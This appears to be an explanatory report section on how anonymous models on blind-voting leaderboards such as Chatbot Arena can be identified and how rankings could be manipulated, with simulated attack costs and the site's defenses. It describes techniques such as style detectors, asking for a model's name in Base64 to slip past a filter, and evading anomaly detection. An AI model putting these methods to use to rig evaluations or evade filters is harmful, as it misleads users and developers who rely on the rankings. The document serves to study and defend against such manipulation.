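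If the detector checks the two responses separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, it will raise a false alarm on about 9.75% of the pairs without the target, and only about 9% of its alarms will be correct. If a stricter detector raised false alarms on only 0.5% of those pairs and still found 95% of the target's responses, about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. In practice, stricter detectors usually miss more of the target's responses.

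The share of correct alarms also depends on whether the detector is built to recognize a single model or a company. If a company has enough models on the site to appear in 10% of pairs, a detector for that company's style with the same 5% error rates would be right in 68% of its alarms. Recognizing a company is easier than recognizing one of its models because the models resemble each other and because a pair is more likely to include any of them than one in particular.

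The 98% that Desai and colleagues report is the share of the three companies' texts that the LLMs attributed correctly, not the share of "Claude" verdicts that were right. On a site that often showed Kimi K3, many "Claude" verdicts would be wrong, and the errors would mostly benefit or harm one competitor.

### Image models

Some arenas have visitors vote on images instead of text. Two studies by overlapping teams found that image models are easy to identify even if the attacker can't choose the prompts. Both used 280 prompts from a public image ranking and compared each anonymous image with images the candidate models had made from the same prompt. Naseh, Suri and colleagues identified the right one of 19 models about 87% of the time, compared with 5% by chance (*Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*, October 2025). Naseh, Peng and colleagues reached 91% with 22 models (*Identifying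 Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, January 2026).

The method works because an image model tends to produce similar pictures from the same description, while pictures from different models differ in whatever the description leaves open, such as color and composition. Closely related models were also easier to tell apart than in the text studies. In the 2025 study, the method confused two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5 about 3% of the time.

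This method needs new images for each new description, whereas a text detector can be reused after training. With five images from every model, it was about 85% accurate and cost about $5.40 per anonymous image. Naseh, Peng and colleagues call this cost negligible for a large organization, but checking 10,000 different descriptions would cost about $54,000, which could deter an individual.

Both studies also tested whether an image came from one particular target model. In the 2026 study, the method was right 99.2% of the time on average, but only about one image in 22 came from the target, so always answering "no" would have been right 95.5% of the time. A more informative measure is the share of the target's images that the method finds at a fixed false-alarm rate. In the 2025 study, with false alarms limited to 2%, the method found all of HiDream's images but only 71% of FLUX.1-dev's,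 even though its overall accuracy for FLUX.1-dev was 96.4%.

A developer might be able to generate images only with its own model. In that case, the 2026 method found 65% of the target's images and wrongly flagged 6% of the others. Its accuracy was 92.6%, lower than always answering "no" would achieve. If one image in 22 comes from the target, only about a third of the images the method flags would be the target's.

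Naseh, Peng and colleagues tried to hide the source by making small changes to each image. The mildest changes reduced identification from 90% to 75%. The strongest reduced it to 46%, but they were more visible and could have affected people's votes.

### Simulated changes to a ranking

Identifying anonymous models matters most for a ranking if someone does it to vote for a particular model regardless of quality. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated how many such votes it would take to change Arena's ranking by adding simulated votes to about 1.67 million real ones, using a detector with 95% accuracy. They counted both votes and interactions, which are all questions submitted to the site, including those after which the attacker doesn't vote because the target model seems to be absent.

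| Change in rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

An attacker needed hundreds to a few thousand votes to change a model's ranking, but tens of thousands of interactions or more to find opportunities to cast them. The number of interactions is therefore the better measure of effort. The rankings of models with few votes were generally easier to change, which makes low-ranked models more vulnerable.

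The vote counts are probably too low for a detector with that error rate. With 129 models, a target appears in about 1.6% of pairs, and the 3,127 votes are 1.5% of the 206,000 interactions. If the detector also raised false alarms on 5% of the other pairs, the attacker would vote in about 6.4% of interactions, or more than 13,000 times. So the published counts seem to leave out most of the mistaken votes.

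Mistaken votes might not change the ranking much because they are spread across more than a hundred models, while correct votes all go to the target. In the example with 10,000 pairs, an attacker who acted on every alarm would cast 95 votes for the target and 495 for other models, an average of fewer than three each. A detector can therefore help promote a model even if most of its alarms are wrong. The mistaken votes would, however, make the attacker easier for anyone monitoring the site to notice.

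Min and colleagues found that an attacker needs fewer interactions. Arena calculates all its ratings together, so a vote between two other models can also slightly change the target's position. They raised their targets by about 10 places with 20,000 new votes when they exploited this, compared with about 4 places when they relied only on pairs that contained the target. These vote counts include the attacker's abstentions, so a vote here corresponds to an interaction in the earlier study.

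According to their summary, hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a model's rank, but the main experiments used 20,000. Those experiments also gave the attacker the models' real names, and the targets were mostly older models far from the top of the rankings. When the researchers hid the names in half of the pairs, the gain fell to 4 to 6 places. In a more realistic test with 25 models, a trained classifier and about 23,000 existing votes, four target models rose by an average of 3 to 5 places.

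Cho and Kim ran a similar simulation with about 140,000 votes released in July 2025. Moving OpenAI's o3 from fifth place to first took 22,200 interactions with InterPol and between 21,800 and 26,400 with the simpler detectors, so better identification made little difference. It helped more with Llama 4 Scout, which started in 45th place. Moving that model to first took 64,700 interactions with InterPol and 109,100 with a detector based on the number of characters.

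All these figures come from simulations, because testing the attack on the live site would have corrupted its ranking. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated that an attack would cost $440 in total if the site had no bot protection and no limit on votes per account, but Arena already had some defenses and added others after they reported the problem in August 2024. At the time of the paper, Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking in this way. Cho and Kim did not model the site's defenses, and they describe their counts as evidence of relative risk, not the cost of a real attack. Min and colleagues simulated several defenses, which reduced the gains without eliminating them. For example, discarding votes that contradicted the models' existing ratings reduced the gain from about 10 places to 6 or 7 at the strictest setting.

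### Whether ordinary voters can recognize a model

These studies measure how well programs can identify models. No published experiment appears to have asked ordinary people to name the model behind an unlabeled response, so nobody knows how often Arena's voters recognize a model by its style.

The nearest evidence is on detecting machine-written text, not on identifying which model wrote it. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people on whether a person or a machine had written a news article. As a group, the participants could not reliably tell the difference for any of the six LLMs tested. People who reported more expertise in the subject tended to judge more accurately.

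People may still be able to distinguish one model from another. Someone who can't tell an LLM's news article from a journalist's might notice that one chatbot always opens with praise and another uses tables. News articles also follow strict conventions, which leave less room for such habits than conversation does. Each participant in the study made about two judgments, which is too few to show whether some individuals were consistently good at the task.

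Regular visitors to Arena have more practice at identifying models than the participants in that study. The site shows both models' names after every vote, so visitors who guess find out immediately whether they were right. Someone who votes hundreds of times could learn what the most common models' responses are typically like without intending to.

Even a small number of voters who recognize a model and always vote for it could affect the top of the ranking, where changing three votes in a hundred can erase the gap between first and fifth place. If two models are equally good, six such voters in a hundred are enough to change three votes, because half of them would have voted for that model anyway. Voters who recognize and prefer the other model would offset some of this, so the size of the bias would depend on which companies people recognize and how they feel about them.

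To measure this directly, researchers could show people pairs of unlabeled responses and ask them to vote, then to name the model behind each response and state their confidence. Some pairs should contain none of the well-known models, to show how often people claim to recognize a model that isn't there. The researchers would also have to compare those votes with votes by people who weren't asked to guess, because being asked could make participants pay more attention to style.

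## Blind voting on Chatbot Arena in practice

Arena can control when names appear, which votes count and how many votes one person can cast, but not whether voters recognize a model's style. These rules blind visitors but not developers, who can test unreleased models on the site under codenames and know which codename is theirs.

LMArena became Arena on January 28, 2026, and Arena Intelligence now runs the site. Arena reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries when it announced the new name. The company sells evaluations to AI labs and other businesses, so its customers may include developers whose models it ranks. According to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, its annual revenue rate reached $100 million in June 2026.

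### How the site keeps names hidden

Arena reveals both models' names after a vote, then draws a new anonymous pair, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. This prevents anyone from voting again on the same pair once they know the names.

Arena's video rankings started on a Discord server, where several people could vote on the same two clips and the models' names appeared after two votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that the site counted only the votes cast before the names appeared. Since the move to Arena's own website, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote.

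Visitors can also ask a model what it is. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues asked seven models "Who are you?" 1,000 times each. At least 91.8% of each model's answers contained the name of its family or developer, though usually not the exact version.

The site discards votes when a response mentions a model's name. The researchers point out that a visitor might evade this filter by asking for the name in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. In July 2025, Arena strengthened a second filter, in which an LLM flags conversations where the visitor tried to find out the model's identity. The site discards these votes, which make up less than 4% of the total. In January 2026, Arena began applying its filters more consistently, which barely changed the rankings.

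Both filters remove the vote, but a visitor who learns a model's name in one conversation can still use what they learned about its style in the next. The 4% includes only people who asked openly, so it doesn't measure how many recognized a model without asking.

### Defenses against organized voting

Huang, Nasr and colleagues warned Chatbot Arena in August 2024 that attackers could identify anonymous models and vote for a favorite, and Min and colleagues sent a similar warning that September. The site already had bot protection from Cloudflare, limits on how fast people could vote, and a system for detecting malicious users. After working with the first team, it began adding login and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots.

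These defenses can't make an attack impossible, so Huang, Nasr and colleagues assess them by how much they add to its cost:

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions or votes the attacker submits, $m$ is the number allowed per account, and the three prices are for an account, one action and the program that identifies the target model. The brackets mean that $N/m$ is rounded up to a whole number of accounts.

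Suppose an attacker needs 45,000 interactions, each account allows 100, an account costs $1, solving a reCAPTCHA costs $0.002, and the detector costs $440. All of these prices except the last are invented. The attacker needs 450 accounts and pays $450 + $90 + $440 = $980. If the site allows only 20 interactions per account and requires a phone number, which raises the price of an account to $5, the total is $11,780, almost all of it for accounts. Rate limits and login therefore work best together, because an attacker spends little on accounts if they are free or if each one can vote without limit.

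| Defense | What it makes more expensive | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bot protection | Voting with a simple script | Scripts that imitate a person using a browser |
| reCAPTCHA | Every automated action | Paid services that solve the tests |
| Rate limits | Many votes from one account or internet address | Many accounts or addresses |
| Login | Each additional account | Bought accounts, and guests if login is optional |
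| Detection of unusual voters | Voting for one model again and again | Attackers who otherwise vote like everyone else |
| Limits on repeated prompts | Reusing a detector's training questions | Detectors that work on new questions |

Login seems to have remained optional. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which the site has since replaced, described plans for an optional login, and *Arena (AI platform)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of the Wikipedia article from 2026, still lists registration as optional. Requiring login could also harm the ranking, because people might stop voting or ask different questions if they had to identify themselves.

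To detect malicious users, Huang, Nasr and colleagues calculated how probable a user's votes would be if that user had the same preferences as ordinary voters. They then simulated ordinary voters and flagged the user if at most 1% of them cast votes that were at least as improbable. This test caught attackers who voted at random on pairs that didn't include their target model, but attackers who followed the public ranking on those pairs easily avoided detection.

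The researchers' defense was to publish a slightly inaccurate ranking. An attacker who copied its errors would stand out, but everyone else would get a less accurate ranking. Their 1% threshold would also flag about one in a hundred honest voters, including people with unusual taste.

Arena added a filter for statistically anomalous voters in September 2025. The changelog describes their votes as arbitrary but doesn't give the threshold or the number of votes removed, so outsiders can't tell how many were attempts at manipulation. Arena also publishes its ranking code and part of its data so that others can check the results, but an attacker can use the same data to learn how ordinary people vote.

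Chatbot Arena's limit on repeated prompts has become less useful. Since July 2025, the site has counted only some of the votes on its most common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. This makes an attack more expensive if the detector works only on questions it was trained on. At $2.20 per question, preparing a detector for 45,000 different questions would cost $99,000. But InterPol and the latest LLMs don't need to be prepared for each question.

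None of these measures would stop a rich attacker from hiring people to vote normally except when they recognize the target model. A company's fans would be even harder to detect, since each might cast only a few votes and nobody would have organized them.

### Evidence of manipulation

As of January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking, and they don't seem to have announced a confirmed case since. The researchers only simulated their attacks.

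One anonymous Reddit user claimed to have used a script to vote for particular models on Chatbot Arena and to have won at least $10,000 by betting on the ranking. The site's team replied that a simple script would not get past its defenses, but apparently didn't confirm that it had found and removed those votes. Outsiders can't check either account without the site's records.

The financial motive, at least, is well documented. Struct's *will anthropic have a 1 ai model by june 30* shows a betting market that pays out if an Anthropic model has the highest Arena score. Two related markets, one on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of May 2026 and the other at the end of June, each traded roughly $1 million.

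A few votes can decide first place when the leaders are nearly tied. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM searched 57,477 Arena votes for the ones that most affected the ranking. Removing two of them put a different version of GPT-4 in first place. In both votes, the previous leader had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

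The researchers reanalyzed real votes; they didn't stage an attack. The two voters may have been honest, and an attacker can add votes but can't delete other people's. The researchers also chose the two votes after seeing all the results, which someone voting on the live site can't do. Still, reading a narrow lead as a difference in quality assumes that the ranking contains no such handful of odd votes. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, was much more stable. Changing its leader required removing 92 of its 3,355 judgments (2.74%).

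### Codenamed models

In March 2024, LMSYS (2024) published rules that let developers test unreleased models on the site without revealing who made them. Under the current rules, each hidden model has its own codename, which visitors see after voting. According to Arena, the test runs until the rating is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the developer withdraws the model. Arena gives the developer the results privately and removes the model from the site.

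Developers can test several hidden variants of a model. Hidden models never face each other, but the rules allow them to appear in up to 80% of battles. If a variant does badly, the developer can drop it and keep its score out of the public ranking. Developers can't do this with a released model, because once testing begins, the site won't stop it and will publish the score.

A model's developer may be able to identify its anonymous answers with near certainty, even though voters don't know who made the model. Huang, Nasr and colleagues note that a developer who runs the model on its own servers could save the model's replies and search them for an exact match with an anonymous answer on the site. This would produce almost no false alarms, whereas a detector based on style can produce many. A developer could also watermark the model's answers with a hidden pattern of word choices, or train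 the model to respond to a secret phrase in a distinctive way.

There is no public evidence that any developer has used such methods to vote for its own models. If one did, filters for leaked names would not stop it, and the site would have to rely on voting limits and on detecting unusual voters.

Visitors can also learn to recognize a hidden model. Its codename stays the same across battles, so regular visitors can connect its answers. Asking the model which company made it can also reveal the developer. No published record from 2026 appears to show how often visitors correctly guess who made a codenamed model.

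A codename can itself become famous. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, known as "nano-banana", joined the image rankings in August 2025. A week later, Arena reported that interest in the model had increased image requests so much that people were asking for pictures in a part of the site where models couldn't make them. Google has since used the name for released models, such as nano-banana-2 in 2026. Visitors who came to the site hoping to see nano-banana would still have voted without seeing its name, but they probably had an idea of what its images looked like.

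### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and the site's reply

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues argued that private testing distorted the ranking in favor of a few large companies. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI developer with its own models on the site. The team found that Meta tested 27 private models between January and March 2025. The next highest totals were 10 for Google and 7 for Amazon, according to The Decoder.

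The researchers could count these models only by breaking their anonymity, which they did by asking the models who had trained them. The site now discards votes when users ask this kind of question. The method can miss models that refuse to answer and misattribute those that name the wrong company, as GPT-4o did when it identified itself as a version of Claude. LMArena's reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, disputed several of the paper's figures but not Meta's 27 tests.

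The main disagreement was over how much a developer gains by testing many variants and releasing the one with the highest score. The Decoder reports a gain of around 100 points from ten nearly identical variants. LMArena replied that this figure came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

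A rough calculation supports the site's figure if the variants are equally good. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, random error in a model's score has a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{400}{\ln 10} \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{3000}} \approx 6.3 \text{ points}$$

The highest of 50 normally distributed errors averages 2.25 standard deviations above zero, so the top scorer among 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high. Ties make the scores less noisy and would bring this closer to 11. With ten identical variants, the gain would be about 10 points, and a gain of 100 would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than chance would produce after 3,000 votes.

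The result changes if the variants differ in true strength. If their true strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best-scoring of ten would be about 32 points above their average, but only about 3 of those points would be luck. The other 29 would remain no matter how many new votes came in, because the developer would have found a variant that Arena's voters do prefer.

LMArena considers this a benefit because the site helps the developer find its best model. But a company that can build and test ten variants has an advantage over one that can build and test only one, and the variant Arena's voters like most may not be the best for other purposes. The 11 points are also a large advantage near the top of the ranking, where only 20 points separated first place from fifth in November 2026.

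New votes reduce the part of a model's score that is due to luck, but only gradually if the old votes still count. If a model has 3,000 votes from before its release and its score is 11 points too high by luck, 3,000 new votes would reduce the error to about 5.5 points, and 27,000 would reduce it to about 1. In September 2025, Chatbot Arena began marking scores that include pre-release votes as preliminary until the model has enough votes from after its release.

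Singh and colleagues also objected that the same model could receive different scores. One model, submitted twice, scored 1,069 and 1,054. LMArena answered that the margins of error overlapped, so there was no evidence that the two copies differed. That is correct, but it doesn't refute the objection, because a developer that can choose which score to publish benefits from random differences between identical copies.

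Both sides are partly right about whether the testing was secret. The rules for anonymous testing had been public since March 2024, but they didn't explicitly say that developers could test several variants at once. LMArena promised to add this. It also denied favoring large companies, saying that any developer could submit as many variants as LMArena's system could handle and that Cohere had tested nine models before release in 2025.

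Private tests can also provide training data, because Arena shares conversations with the developers of the hidden models. According to LMArena's reply, the paper claimed that training on data from the site could improve performance by 112%. LMArena objected that this result came from Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions graded by an LLM judge, not from human votes. The experiment therefore does not show how much such data would improve a model's rank on the site.

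Meta's Llama 4 is the clearest example of a developer adapting a model to the voters. The software developer Simon Willison recounts that the version that did well on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released. The Decoder reports that Meta later acknowledged optimizing that version for the site, and that the ordinary version did significantly worse. Hiding names couldn't have prevented this, since the voters may have honestly preferred the answers they saw. Under the site's current rules, a developer that wants a published score before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, and Arena removes the score if it finds a difference.

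### Style control and other corrections

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or has more headings, lists and bold type. Arena's style control estimates the average effect of these features and removes it from the scores. It does so by adding a term to the formula for the probability that model A beats model B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \beta x)}}$$

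As before, $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the models' strengths. The new $x$ measures how much longer or more heavily formatted A's answer is than B's, and $\beta$ is the effect of that difference on votes. With several features, each has its own $x$ and $\beta$. The fitting procedure estimates these effects and the strengths together, so a model should no longer score higher just because it writes more.

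Suppose that two models, A and B, are equally good, but A writes longer answers and $\beta x$ is always 0.2. A will win 55% of the votes and lead by 35 points in an ordinary ranking. Style control reduces that lead to zero. Now suppose that 6% of voters recognize A from its vocabulary and always vote for it, while the rest vote as before. A wins 57.7% of the votes and leads by 54 points. If the estimated effect of length stays the same, because it comes mostly from battles between other models, style control again removes 35 points. A still leads by 19 points, which would look like a difference in quality even though they come from voters recognizing A.

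Style control can't restore anonymity because it changes the scores after people have voted on answers shown with their usual wording and layout. It adjusts for length and formatting but doesn't adjust for word choice, which identifies models far more reliably than length does. The same adjustment also doesn't suit every kind of question. In August 2025, Arena stopped using style control by default for its search ranking after finding that style affected search votes differently.

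A newer correction accounts for the company behind a model. Since March 2026, the site has turned 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to a model of their choice, into battles between two random anonymous models. Arena found that a model had an advantage in these battles if it came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. When Arena began counting these votes in May 2026, it added a term to its formula to correct for this advantage.

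This effect appears in real votes, but it could have several causes. Someone who has been talking to Claude might recognize another Anthropic model and favor it. They might have chosen Claude for its style and like the same style again without recognizing it. Or an Anthropic model might be better at continuing a conversation that another Anthropic model began. Arena could test whether names matter by hiding the model's identity in some of the earlier chats. If the advantage were just as large in those cases, knowing the name would not explain it.

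The correction also seems to use one average for all companies. If models from one company gained 60 points in these battles and models from another gained 20, subtracting 40 from both would overrate the first company's models by 20 points and underrate the second's by 20 in those battles. The effect on the overall ranking would be smaller, because most votes come from ordinary battles.

### Humaine, a blind ranking with recruited voters

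Prolific, a British company that recruits people for research, runs a blind ranking called Humaine. BGR's *These 7 AI Chatbots Are Better Than ChatGPT, According To Users* reports that almost 25,000 people in the United Kingdom and the United States compared 28 models in anonymous pairs, holding longer conversations on subjects they cared about or knew well. They assessed each model on how well it did the task and handled a changing conversation, how it communicated and how trustworthy it seemed.

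Prolific recruits its voters, so it can include people of different ages, ethnic groups and political views, while Arena has to accept whoever visits. Recruitment would also make it harder for a company's fans to join in large numbers. But a long conversation contains more of a model's habits than a single answer does, so a participant who uses one chatbot every day might recognize it more easily on Humaine than on Arena.

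Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was first in both rankings at the time of BGR's report. Claude models were second and third on Arena, but the best of them was 11th on Humaine. Arena's visitors may have recognized Claude and favored it, but there are other possible explanations. Arena's visitors tend to be more technical, and may have asked more of the questions that Claude answers well. The two sites also asked voters to judge different things. Prolific, which runs Humaine, could test for recognition more easily than Arena, because it can question its participants after each comparison.
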